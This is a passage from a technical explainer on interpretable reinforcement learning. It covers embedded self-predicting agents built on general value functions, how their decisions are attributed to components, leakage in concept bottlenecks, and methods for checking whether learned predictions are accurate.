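| Both | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Zakershahrak concludes that accurate knowledge and good control need different internal representations. The top row is weak evidence for that because that network wasn't trained to earn rewards, and the bottom row shows one network doing nearly as well at both. But the top row shows that a network can have an almost perfect map of reachable cells and still make bad moves. The action output doesn't take the map as an input, so a better map won't necessarily improve the moves.

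### Q-values computed from GVFs

The ESP model consists of two networks in a row. The GVF network takes a state and an action and outputs a list of predictions, Q_F(s, a). A combining function C, or combiner, turns this list into a single Q-value:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Each GVF predicts what will happen if the agent takes action a now and follows this rule at every later step. The predictions therefore describe the policy they determine, which is why Lin and colleagues call them self-predictions.

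In the corridor, suppose the GVFs predict docking and falling, and C multiplies these predictions by 8 and −8. Docking has predictions of (0.5, 0) and a Q-value of 4, the highest of the three actions. If the robot stays for a step, it will dock on the next step, so the correct predictions for staying are (0.25, 0), with a Q-value of 2. The earlier predictions for staying, (0.125, 0.0625), were for a robot that still sometimes drove to the stairs.

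Reward decomposition is a special case in which the GVFs predict the parts of the reward and C adds them up. If the GVFs have a discount factor of 0, they no longer predict the future, and C works directly on features of the present step.

The combiner can be non-linear, which helps when the same change matters more in some situations than in others. In Tug of War, the last tenth of the damage to a base can decide the game, while the first tenth may hardly matter. But no combiner can make up for features that don't capture a difference. Total speed, for example, didn't distinguish the two robots that earned different rewards.

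### Two updates from one step

The learning algorithm, ESP-DQN, is a variant of the deep Q-network. It stores each step with its state, action, reward r, cumulants F and next state s′. It also keeps an older copy of both networks, which supplies stable training targets. Let a* be the action with the highest Q-value in s′ according to the copy. With a prime for the copy's outputs, the two targets are

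GVF target: F + γQ_F′(s′, a*)

value target: r + βQ′(s′, a*)

where γ is the discount factor for the predictions and β the one for the reward. When the episode ends, only F and r remain. For staying in the corridor, F is (0, 0) and a* is docking, so the GVF target is 0.5 × (0.5, 0) = (0.25, 0), as it should be.

The GVF loss adjusts the GVF network, and the value loss adjusts only the combiner, which treats the predictions as fixed inputs. This separation helps keep the predictions' labels accurate. If the value loss could also change the GVF network, training might make a prediction less accurate whenever that made the Q-values more accurate. It might also leave errors uncorrected if they cancel in the Q-value, as when adding 1 to both of the corridor's successor features left its value at 1. The value loss still affects the GVFs indirectly, because a better combiner changes a*, which changes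 the policy whose outcomes the GVFs have to predict.

Ruggeri and colleagues write that engineers can train this architecture end to end. But Lin and colleagues' own algorithm keeps the losses separate, and merging them would remove that protection.

### When the learning settles

The predictions depend on the policy, the policy on the Q-values, and the Q-values on the predictions, so it isn't obvious that learning ever settles. Lin and colleagues prove that it does for a version with tables instead of networks. One table holds the GVFs. The combiner is another table, which divides the possible predictions into cells and stores one Q-value per cell. The theorem has four conditions:

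- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step sizes shrink suitably, as in the standard proof for Q-learning.
- If one update of the GVFs puts two state-action pairs in the same cell, the same update of the Q-values gives them equal values.
- A small enough change in a prediction leaves it in the same cell.
- The algorithm waits long enough before it refreshes the older copy.

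The policy then converges to the best possible one with probability 1, and the GVFs end up within any chosen margin of their true values for that policy.

In the proof, the GVFs settle first, because their targets stay fixed between refreshes. Once they are close enough to their targets, they stop moving between cells, and the combiner's entries can settle too. Each interval between refreshes therefore amounts to one approximate Bellman update of all the Q-values. If every update is accurate to within ε, the value of the resulting policy eventually falls short of the optimum by at most 2βε/(1 − β)², or 19,800ε when β = 0.99. A small enough ε still rules out every policy except the best, because a finite world has a smallest non-zero shortfall. From then on, the GVFs are learning about a fixed policy.

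Taken literally, the third condition fails for any table that divides a continuous range into more than one cell, because a prediction exactly on a boundary has neighbours on both sides. The proof uses the condition only at the values the GVFs converge to, so those values must not lie on a boundary. Lin and colleagues leave open whether learning converges when the algorithm refreshes the copy after every step. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, but ordinary deep Q-learning has no general convergence guarantee with them either.

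### Crediting a preference to its components

To explain why the agent prefers action a to action b, Lin and colleagues divide the difference in Q-values among the GVFs. If the combiner is a weighted sum, each GVF contributes its weight times the difference between its predictions for a and b. In the corridor, the agent prefers docking to the stairs. The prediction differences are 0.5 and −0.5 and the weights are 8 and −8, so each GVF contributes 4 to the Q-value difference of 8.

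A non-linear combiner has no fixed weights, so Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method originally meant for scoring the inputs of a neural network. It moves in a straight line from the predictions for b to the predictions for a, and averages the combiner's slope along the way. The weight of GVF i is

θᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂xᵢ (x_b + t(x_a − x_b)) dt

where x_a and x_b are the two lists of predictions. Their program approximates the integral with 30 steps.

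Suppose a delivery robot's GVFs predict the chance x of delivering a parcel and the share y of battery charge left afterwards, and its combiner has learned C = 10xy.

| Action | Chance of delivery | Charge left | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Back route | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Between the back route and the direct route, the average slope is 7 for delivery and 6 for charge. The better chance of delivery contributes 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and the lower charge contributes −0.4 × 6 = −2.4. Together they account for the whole difference in Q-value, 0.4.

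Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if the prediction differences, multiplied by their weights, add up to the difference in Q-values. Every integrated-gradient explanation is sound, apart from a small approximation error, but so are some absurd explanations. In the same comparison, weights of 0 for delivery and −1 for charge also give 0.4, yet they suggest that the robot prefers the direct route because it drains the battery. The reason to trust the integrated-gradient weights is that they come from the combiner's own slopes, which soundness does not require.

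The weights also depend on the baseline, which is the action the agent rejected. Compared with waiting, the direct route gains 3 from delivery and 0 from charge. An engineer could instead add up the explanations for "direct route over back route" and "back route over waiting". The total is again 3, but now delivery contributes 4.2 and charge −1.2. If the combiner were a weighted sum, both methods would give the same contributions. So a user who learns that charge played no part in one comparison can't assume the same of another. The points along the line are a further problem in a trained network. They are mixtures of predictions that may not belong to any real action, and the combiner may never have been trained on such inputs.

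### Minimal sufficient explanations

An agent with 131 GVFs produces 131 contributions for every pair of actions. Lin and colleagues shorten this list by using the minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages. They extend this idea from reward decomposition to non-linear combiners.

Suppose five GVFs contribute +5, +3, +1, −4 and −2, so the agent prefers its action by a margin of 3. The negative contributions have a total magnitude of 6. The largest positive contribution, 5, is too small to outweigh them, but 5 + 3 = 8 is enough, so the explanation consists of the first two GVFs. Sometimes several sets of the same size qualify. For example, if the third contribution were +2, the first and third GVFs would also suffice, since 5 + 2 = 7. Lin and colleagues add the positive contributions from the largest down, which selects 5 and 3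 in both cases.

The short list leaves out the reasons against the action. In this example, a reader who sees only +5 and +3 could mistake a fairly close decision for an easy one. Showing one more number next to the list, the total of the negative contributions, would prevent this.

### Learning in three games

Lin and colleagues compared ESP agents with two kinds of deep Q-network in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Tug of War, training each agent ten times. One kind had the same two networks in a row but no cumulants, so the numbers passed between the networks could represent anything. The other had only the combiner network, which took the state directly as its input.

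In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, all the agents ended up performing equally well after about the same amount of experience. In Tug of War, where each run trained against the same fixed opponent, the ESP agents did as well as the others or better. The competitor with 17 unlabelled numbers between its networks consistently failed to learn, unlike the ESP agent with 17 GVFs. With 131 numbers the competitor did learn, though more slowly than the ESP agent. Lin and colleagues suspect that 17 numbers are too few for a network that also has to learn what each number should represent. If so, training on named signals helped the agent learn, as well as helping to explain its decisions.

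They also checked the GVFs against simulations of the agent's current policy, for every action in a set of test states. The error was small at the end of training in all three games. In Cart Pole it started low, because an untrained agent predictably drops the pole almost at once, then rose sharply before falling. The test states came from the agent's own play, so the low error is little evidence of accuracy in situations the agent seldom meets.

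The 131-GVF agent also sometimes predicted negative numbers of surviving units, which is impossible. Lin and colleagues suggest an output function that can't go below zero. This would prevent negative predictions, but a prediction of zero could be just as wrong when units survive, and harder to notice.

### What the explanations showed

Many of the explanations agreed with common sense. In one Lunar Lander position, the rocket was falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the agent preferred the main engine. Predicted velocity was enough to explain why it preferred this to doing nothing, and predicted landing was enough to explain why it preferred this to the left engine, which would have made the rotation worse.

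A mirror test exposed a flaw in the Cart Pole agent. With the cart near the right edge and moving right, the agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's predicted position. Lin and colleagues then reversed the sign of every number in the state, which put the cart near the left edge and moving left. The agent pushed left again, toward the edge. This time the explanation was the angle of the pole, and the agent gave too little weight to the edge. They concluded that it had not learned how dangerous the left edge is, presumably because it had seldom been there.

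In Tug of War, an ESP agent faced an opponent it had not trained against. A large attack was coming in the bottom lane, and the agent had 1,500 minerals, enough for a defence. It added a single building there and lost the base. Its GVFs predicted that a larger purchase would protect the base, but the damage it expected to do later in the top lane contributed more to its choice. Lin and colleagues think the agent undervalued the defence because its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack.

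These explanations are specific enough to suggest what to train on next, but Lin and colleagues didn't retrain the agents to confirm either diagnosis. In the Tug of War case, the contributions also don't show whether the combiner gave too much weight to the top lane or the GVFs were wrong about the future because they had learned from a different opponent. Simulating the rest of the game against the new opponent would help to distinguish between these faults.

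### Information hidden in small errors

An embedded prediction affects the Q-values, but it may do so for a reason not described by its label. Suppose the true stairs prediction is 0.125 in both an empty hallway and a crowded one, but the GVF network outputs 0.124 in the empty hallway and 0.126 in the crowded one. If the combiner has learned a steep drop in value between 0.124 and 0.126, the robot will avoid the crowd. The prediction error is only 0.001 in each hallway, and integrated gradients will attribute the whole preference to the stairs prediction.

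Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts and then choose a label from those predictions alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, with tumour grade as one of its concepts. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its number for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

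*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes artificial datasets in which the concepts carry no information about the label. A model that passed on its concept predictions as continuous numbers still classified accurately. When the researchers rounded the predictions to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing.

Rounding concepts to yes or no doesn't always prevent leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may occur with any form of concept, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes it as weaker but still present with yes-or-no concepts. Parisini and colleagues rule it out by definition for one kind of model, which uses yes-or-no concepts and whose final part is trained on the true concepts instead of the predicted ones. Rounding also discards much of the information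 in a prediction such as an expected amount of damage.

The ESP model lies between the extremes. Its GVFs and combiner train on separate losses, so the value loss can't push hidden information into the GVFs. But the combiner learns from the predicted values, including their errors, and can use any pattern in them. Parisini and colleagues list an incomplete set of concepts as one cause of leakage. This matters for hand-made cumulants because the more of the reward they miss, the more the combiner gains from other information. Supplying features therefore includes checking that the set is complete. Lin and colleagues consider the effort of supplying features worthwhile in many applications.

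An engineer could test for leakage by replacing the agent's GVF predictions with values from simulation. If the prediction errors were harmless noise, the agent should choose at least as well as before. A worse result would suggest leakage but not prove it. For example, if a GVF network always predicts twice the true number of falls, the combiner would learn to halve the penalty for each fall, and the agent would then do too little to avoid falling when given correct predictions. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which is how much more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor that knows the true concepts. For an ESP agent, an engineer could approximate this by training a second combiner on simulated GVF values. If the original combiner still estimates returns more accurately, and the second one had enough training, the extra accuracy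 must come from something other than the named quantities.

Lin and colleagues didn't run such a test. The competitor with 17 unlabelled numbers failed, which suggests that their agent owed much of its success to the named signals, but this doesn't rule out leakage. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning, still treats leakage in that setting as an open question.

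### Later agents with readable parts

Recent work has taken up parts of the ESP design. *Prism* (2026) presents a Go agent that chooses its moves through a bottleneck of concepts. To test whether the concepts affect the moves, the researchers replaced the assigned concept in 500 positions with each of five others and counted how often the move changed. An engineer could test GVFs the same way, by changing one prediction at a time and recording the agent's choice.

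In another test, the researchers replaced the agent's move with a random legal one whenever a particular concept was active. For concept C16, active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. The win rate fell by 7 to 9 points for three other concepts and by less than 5 for the remaining 60. These results show in which positions good moves matter most, but not what C16 means, since random moves in important positions would hurt any agent.

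*VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) estimates the value as a linear or quadratic function of readable state features, so the value can be attributed to single features and pairs of features. In the taxi game, the method identified having the passenger on board as an important subgoal. The features describe the present state and don't predict the future. The estimate is used to give the agent extra rewards during training, so it influences what the agent learns, but the agent doesn't use it to compare actions afterwards.

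An engineer must train a new agent to use an ESP model, whereas predictions learned beside the agent, like those of Ruggeri and colleagues, work for an existing one. Few studies help an engineer choose between the two approaches. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found that only 55 of 238 papers compared their explanations with those of another method. Lin and colleagues compared their agents' scores with those of other agents, but did not compare their explanations with any others.

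### From observations to predictions

An ESP explanation can attribute a decision to the falls that the GVFs predict, but it doesn't show which sensor readings produced that prediction, because the GVF network is as opaque as any other neural network. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, can help identify those readings. Here the players are the features of the state. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order.

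The same idea works for a combiner. In the delivery robot's comparison of the direct route with the back route, changing delivery first and charge second gives contributions of 3.6 for delivery and −3.2 for charge. The opposite order gives 2 and −1.6. The averages are 2.8 and −2.4, which match the integrated gradients results for this simple product, but the two methods can differ for other combiners.

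Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish explanations of what an agent does, of the return it gets and of the return it predicts. For predictions, they fill in unknown features by averaging over the states the agent visits that match the known features. In their example, a car passes two road signs. One points right and shows 10 miles, with a predicted return of 8. The other points left and shows 2 miles, with a predicted return of 9. If neither feature is known, the predicted return is 8.5. At the first sign, direction and distance each get −0.25, because either one alone identifies the sign.

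Distance would get this credit even if the network ignored it and looked only at the arrow. Drawing the unknown features independently of the known ones instead gives an unused feature no credit, but the explanation then depends on the network's output for signs that don't exist, such as one pointing right and showing 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach and stress that users must know which one produced the numbers. They also warn against reading Shapley values as causes or as the agent's internal reasoning.

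Their noughts-and-crosses example shows that an explanation of a prediction can miss features that affect the outcome. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its predicted return is 0 in every state. Every square therefore gets an attribution of 0, even the two that threaten an immediate loss unless the agent blocks. An explanation of the actual return gives those two squares the most credit, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. Explaining the Q-values of individual moves would also help, since a move that leaves the threat open has a lower value than the block.

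Beechey and colleagues apply their method to the expected return but note that it extends to other predictions, so an engineer could use it on a single GVF. If much of the robot's stairs prediction came from the number of people in view, the engineer would have a reason to doubt the label, though the label could still be right, because crowds and stairs may simply occur together. Kim and colleagues use approximate Shapley values to estimate how each state variable contributes to their water-tank agent's actions, without using the named predictions in the explanation.

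Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. The largest example in Beechey and colleagues' paper, a small Minesweeper game, has 16 features and 65,536 subsets. The basic description of a Tug of War state has 68 numbers, which would give about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train one network to make predictions from incomplete states and another to output the Shapley values directly. A final correction makes the values add up to the right total. They prove that the results are exact if the networks are flexible enough and reach the lowest possible loss. Trained networks usually don't meet these conditions, and these two learn alongside the agent, so an attribution can be wrong even when the agent acts on the prediction being explained.

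## Checking whether a prediction is right

An agent can act on a prediction of stairs even when the prediction is wrong. The signal that a GVF predicts arrives later, so anyone who records it can compare it with the prediction. How much this comparison reveals depends on which situations it covers and how it measures error, but it can't show whether the signal's name is correct.

### Knowledge that a robot can test

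Sutton's essay *Verification, The Key to AI* argued that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Otherwise a person has to find and correct its mistakes, which becomes impractical once the system has learned thousands of things. For example, a robot that predicts whether it could sit on an object can check by trying, while one that learns to recognise chairs from people's labels needs people to tell it when it is wrong.

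Sutton and colleagues applied this idea to the Critterbot, a robot that can drive into walls for hours without damage. One GVF predicted how many time steps, of about 30 milliseconds each, the robot would take to reach an obstacle. They repeatedly drove the robot at a wall, and the predictions closely matched the recorded counts in three ranges of the proximity sensor. Another GVF predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. When they moved the robot from carpet into the air and then onto a wood floor, the stopping time changed and the prediction adapted.

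These two experiments each tested one prediction, although Sutton and colleagues also ran thousands of learners in real time on laptops. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) measured accuracy on a larger scale. Psychologists use "nexting" to mean continually predicting what will happen next. While the Critterbot followed the walls of a two-metre pen, it learned 2,160 predictions at once, four for each of its 53 sensors and 487 features computed from them. The four predictions used discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, so these correspond to 1, 5, 20 and 80 steps, or 0.1 to 8 seconds. A laptop updated all the predictions in 55 milliseconds, well within the robot's 100-millisecond cycle.

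Modayil and colleagues checked the accuracy of the robot's 8-second prediction of a light sensor, which reached its maximum whenever the robot passed a lamp. They used over three hours of recorded data to calculate the weights that best fitted the returns in hindsight. By the end, the robot's own prediction was almost as accurate as the one from these weights, and most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes. Engineers can also use this comparison to decide what to fix. The robot needs more experience if its learned weights are much worse than the best ones, and better features if even the best weights predict poorly.

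The results are impressive for learning run on a laptop, but they come from one robot following a fixed policy in a small pen. The light predictions were temporarily poor when the robot stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors, which it had rarely done in training.

### Comparing a prediction with what followed

The simplest check is to store a prediction, record the signals that arrive afterwards in a buffer, and compare the prediction with their discounted sum. The difference is the return error. For a steady signal, a buffer of b steps misses a fraction γᵇ of the return. With γ = 0.9875, the Critterbot would need a buffer of about 370 steps, or 37 seconds, to capture 99% of the return.

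When outcomes are random, a single return says little about a prediction. The first corridor robot's correct prediction for the stairs is 0.125, but the return is 0 in two episodes out of three and 0.5 in one out of five. Its standard deviation is 0.2, so it takes about 400 episodes to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.01. The way the engineer measures error matters too:

| Prediction for the stairs | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
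|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (correct) | 0.170 | 0.040 |
| 0 (no falls) | 0.125 | 0.056 |

When falls are rare, predicting that a robot will never fall gives a lower average absolute error than the correct prediction, because the median return, which is 0, minimises absolute error, while a GVF predicts the mean. For rare events, it is therefore better to use squared error, or to average many returns before comparing them with the prediction.

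Kearney and colleagues point out that a buffer covers only the situations the agent has experienced. The resulting error gives the most weight to places the agent visits often and none to places it has not been. A robot that stays in the corridor could have a tiny return error and a useless prediction for the floor above.

### Simulating from chosen states

With a simulator, an engineer can choose the states to test. The simulator runs the policy many times from each state, and the average return is an estimate of the true value. Lin and colleagues checked their GVFs this way.

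Sajed, Chung and White (2018), in *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions*, found that researchers had chosen by intuition how many states to test and how many runs to do from each. One study used 500 states with 500 runs from each, another used 5,000 states with 5,000 runs from each, and a study of a physical system used as few as 10 runs from a state. None of these choices guaranteed that the measured error was close to the true error. Sajed and colleagues derive such a guarantee by bounding the effects of testing only some states, using a limited number of runs, and cutting the runs short.

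They recommend measuring relative error. If v is the true value and v̂ the prediction, the error in a state is

|v̂ − v| / (|v| + τ)

up to a maximum of c. The constant τ prevents division by a number near zero. In their example, two states have true values of −1000 and −1, and the predictions are −990 and −11. Both are off by 10, but with τ = 1 the relative errors are 1% and 500%. A maximum of c = 2 reduces the second to 200%. Because no state can then dominate the average, fewer states are enough. If the engineer knew the true values exactly, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality would require about 740 states to be 95% sure that the measured average is within 0.1 of the true one.

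The choice of τ matters for components that predict rare events. Predicting 0 for the stairs when the correct value is 0.125 counts as an 11% error with τ = 1, but a 93% error with τ = 0.01.

Simulation doesn't test states outside the sample, and it reproduces any mistakes in the simulator. For instance, a simulator in which nobody picks up the robot can't show what happens to the stairs prediction when somebody does.

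### Policies that the agent does not follow

If a GVF is about a policy other than the one the agent is following, its predictions shouldn't be compared with the agent's own returns. The most direct solution is to let the other policy control the robot for a while. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, did this for 795 predictions on the Critterbot, one for each combination of 53 sensors, three discount factors and five simple policies, such as always driving forward. The robot mostly moved at random, but every five seconds on average, it stopped learning and followed one of the five policies for five seconds.

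After 7.3 hours, the average squared error was smaller than the variance of the returns. This is a modest standard, since always predicting the average return would give an error equal to the variance. None of the 795 predictions diverged, although divergence is a danger when an agent learns about one policy while following another. Some predictions had diverged in earlier runs with larger step sizes.

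The tests took up half of the robot's time, and longer horizons would need longer tests. White and colleagues therefore also estimated an error from ordinary experience, without running the other policies. Their estimate uses the temporal-difference error δ and the list of features φ:

E[δφ]ᵀ E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[δφ]

Here E is an average over the robot's experience, weighted to correct for the difference between the two policies. If δ tends to be positive when a feature is active, E[δφ] is not zero, and the learner should still increase that feature's weight. The middle factor adjusts for the features' sizes and overlaps. When the whole expression reaches zero, the learner has nothing more to gain from adjusting the weights of its present features. The learning algorithm already keeps a second set of weights that approximates the last two factors, so the estimate takes little extra computation.

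To test the estimate, White and colleagues reset 265 predictions partway through a run. The estimated error and the error from test drives followed similar curves, but the test drives took twice as long. The researchers then used the estimate to monitor learning about 1,000 random policies, too many to test by driving. A later version, the Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate (RUPEE), uses moving averages and takes a square root. It comes from White's *Developing a Predictive Approach to Knowledge* (2015), which used an online estimate of this kind to track thousands of predictions.

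A prediction can have a RUPEE of zero and still be inaccurate. Suppose a robot touches a wall on 10% of its steps, and the learner's only feature is a constant 1. With γ = 0.9, a prediction of 1 in every situation has an average temporal-difference error of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = 0, so the expression above is zero, even though the prediction is the same in front of a wall as in the middle of the room. Sajed and colleagues add that RUPEE's moving average is biased, because the weights change while it accumulates, and that RUPEE doesn't allow a fair comparison of algorithms that minimise different errors.

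### Low error without anticipation

Even when the return error is measured perfectly, the wrong prediction can have the lower error. Kearney and colleagues illustrate this with a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back to 0, with γ = 0.3. Suppose the pulse lasts 50 steps, and we multiply the return by 1 − γ so that its maximum is 1. The return counts signals from the next step onward, so it rises before the pulse starts and is already 0 on the last step of the pulse.

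One estimate repeats the current signal. Another rises and falls at the right times but is 0.1 too low on each of the 50 steps just before a signal of 1.

| Step | Signal | Scaled return | Error of repeating the signal | Error of the well-timed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps before the pulse | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| One step before the pulse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Middle of the pulse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
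| Second-last step of the pulse | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Last step of the pulse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total over all steps** | | | **2.9** | **5** |

The estimate that repeats the signal has the lower total error, but it adds nothing to what the sensor already provides. If the signal marks a collision, this estimate rises only once the collision has happened. The tracking estimate in Kearney and colleagues' example rises one step later, because it repeats the signal from the previous step. Its total error would be 4.9, which is still less than 5.

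The ranking depends on the error measure and the horizon. With squared errors, the total is 2.2 for repeating the signal and 0.5 for the well-timed estimate, so the better prediction has the lower error. If that estimate were 0.25 too low instead of 0.1, its total would be 3.1 and it would again rank below repeating the signal. With absolute errors, repeating the signal adds about 2/(1 − γ) to the total per pulse, however long the pulse lasts, while an estimate that is slightly too low adds error at every step. Repeating the signal therefore looks best when the signal seldom changes and the horizon is short. With γ = 0.9, repeating the signal would have a total absolute error of about 20, and the well-timed estimate would have a lower one.

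A longer horizon doesn't always solve the problem. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) used recordings of a person controlling a robotic arm to compare two GVFs that differed only in their features. Both predicted the angle of the elbow with γ = 0.99, a horizon of about 2.5 seconds. The GVF that followed the angle had a lower error than the one that anticipated it.

An engineer can detect tracking by measuring the error separately for the steps just before the signal changes. One step before the pulse, the errors in the table are 1 and 0.1, so the better estimate has the smaller error. Modayil and colleagues checked their light prediction in a similar way. They aligned 100 circuits of the pen at the moment the light sensor peaked, and the average prediction rose before the sensor reading did.

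### Predictions built on a poor prediction

Tracking is more harmful when other GVFs use the prediction as their cumulant. Kearney and colleagues demonstrated this in a square room in the video game Minecraft. The agent received the pixels of its view and a signal for whether it was touching something. One GVF, touch, predicted whether a wall was within reach. Two others, touch-left and touch-right, used that prediction as their cumulant to predict whether a wall would be within reach after the agent turned left or right.

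The researchers trained two versions of this system. In one, the touch GVF had a detailed set of features. In the other, its only feature was a constant, so it couldn't distinguish one view from another. Its prediction could only rise when the agent touched a wall and fall afterwards. In both versions, touch-left and touch-right had detailed features.

The touch GVF with the constant feature accumulated less RUPEE than the detailed version over 250,000 steps, averaged over 30 trials, so an engineer who relied on RUPEE would have kept the wrong version. The touch-left and touch-right predictions built on the constant-feature version accumulated only slightly more RUPEE than those built on the detailed version, but they were much worse. Kearney and colleagues plotted 150 examples of the agent walking up to a wall and turning left. Touch-right predicted a wall on the right before the agent turned,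 and touch-left predicted a wall on the left while the agent was turning away from the wall.

No engineer would use a single constant feature for this task, and RUPEE is poorly suited to comparing GVFs with different features because it measures how close each GVF is to the best it can do with its own features. Still, the experiment shows a practical problem. Kearney and colleagues could recognise the bad predictions because the room was simple enough to work out the right answers. Nobody could inspect every GVF in a robot with thousands of them, so an automatic error estimate might be all the engineer had.

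They propose looking at the learning process as well. Their algorithm gives each feature's weight its own step size α, which it increases when successive updates push the weight in the same direction and decreases when they overshoot. A relevant feature should end up with a large, stable weight w and a small step size, so they calculate |w|/α and average it over the features. This measure clearly separated the good and bad versions of all three predictions. The step sizes alone separated the versions of touch-left and touch-right, but not those of touch.

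The measure is promising, but one experiment is little evidence for it. The measure also depends on the units of the features. If an engineer doubles a feature's numerical values, the weight must be halved to keep the same predictions, and the step size must be quartered to keep the same learning speed, so |w|/α doubles. This does not matter for Kearney and colleagues' features, which are all 0 or 1, but it would for raw sensor readings.

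### Truth and justification

Kearney and Pilarski connect these problems to the old philosophical question of what counts as knowledge. On a traditional account, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they are justified in believing it. Someone who guesses the way to a café and happens to be right doesn't know the way, because a lucky guess isn't justified.

Kearney and Pilarski treat a GVF's prediction as true when it agrees with the observed return. A GVF that outputs random numbers will occasionally agree perfectly, so agreement at one moment isn't enough to judge a GVF by. Requiring the prediction to be reliable would address this, but someone has to decide in which situations it must be reliable. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described a driver in an area full of fake barn fronts who happens to look at the only real barn. The driver's belief that it is a barn is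 true, and would be reliable in most places, but not in this one. Kearney and Pilarski argue that a prediction can likewise be reliable in one set of states and unreliable in another, and that no fact about the world determines which set is the right one to test.

They consider accuracy important for justifying a prediction but not sufficient, and suggest that signals from inside the learning process could supply some of the remaining justification. Their worry about the choice of states seems less serious for an engineer with a particular use in mind, because the states that matter are those in which the robot will work, especially those where the prediction could change a decision. But a person has to choose those states, and an error figure means little without a description of the states on which it was measured.

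### The signal and its name

All these checks compare a prediction with a recorded signal, but none tests whether the signal measures what its name suggests. In Horde, for example, the predicted time to an obstacle was the time until an infrared proximity sensor's reading passed a threshold. A dark obstacle that reflects little infrared light might not trigger the sensor in time, so the robot could predict the sensor's readings perfectly and still hit the obstacle.

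The word "safe" has the same weakness. One of Lin and colleagues' Cart Pole GVFs can correctly predict that the pole will spend 30 more steps at a safe angle, but "safe" is the designers' word for a range of angles. A pole that is swinging fast enough may be about to fall while its angle is still in that range.

To check whether a sensor's name is accurate, an engineer needs a record that doesn't come from that sensor. Suppose a robot's underside sensor, labelled "stairs", fires 100 times in a month. Video shows that the robot fell down the stairs 60 of those times and that somebody picked it up the other 40. It also shows five falls that the sensor missed. The sensor detected 60 of 65 falls, but 40% of its signals were false alarms. These figures may change in another building, even if the return error stays the same. An engineer would have to find out what a learned feature responds to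 before naming it and checking the name.

A robot can check whether its predictions are accurate, but not whether people have labelled them correctly. A robot that tests its predictions by sitting down will learn which objects it can sit on, including low tables and sturdy boxes. If a person labels these predictions "chair", the label will be wrong for the tables even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, and the robot has no way to notice. *Making Meaning* (Kearney and Oxton, 2019) describes the claim that categories of things can consist of predictions about sensation as central to this approach. Kearney and Pilarski see an advantage in such a system forming its own categories without people's labels, but anyone who has to read the predictions must still label them later.

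### Predicting how machines fail

*General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both kinds of check in an industrial application. It uses GVFs to predict how long a machine will last and how it will fail. There are no actions to choose, so the GVFs only describe how the machine wears out. One GVF has a cumulant of 1 for every operating cycle until failure, which gives the expected number of cycles left. Each of the others has a cumulant of 1 when the machine fails in a particular way, so without discounting it predicts the probability of that kind of failure.

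Temporal-difference learning is useful here because many maintenance records stop before the machine fails. A network that learns to predict remaining life directly needs records that include the failure, while a GVF can also learn from two consecutive moments in an incomplete record. Yan and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same network design.

The first test used simulated machines with two kinds of failure and covered about 144,000 predictions on 600 of the machines. The average error in remaining life was 6.2% of a machine's lifetime for the general value functions (GVFs) and 7.2% for direct learning. In predicting the kind of failure, the GVFs had an F1 score of 0.85 and direct learning had 0.79. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when there are more missed cases or false alarms.

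The second test used C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated jet engines. The table gives the average error as a share of engine lifetime. The last two columns show results for networks trained on 10% of a pool of short, anonymous fragments, most of which don't include a failure.

| Engines | GVFs, complete records | Direct learning, complete records | GVFs, fragments | Direct learning, fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
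| One operating condition, one fault | 0.224 | 0.283 | 0.228 | 0.410 |
| Six conditions, one fault | 0.218 | 0.223 | 0.257 | 0.633 |
| One condition, two faults | 0.212 | 0.287 | 0.248 | 0.653 |
| Six conditions, two faults | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.244 | 0.618 |

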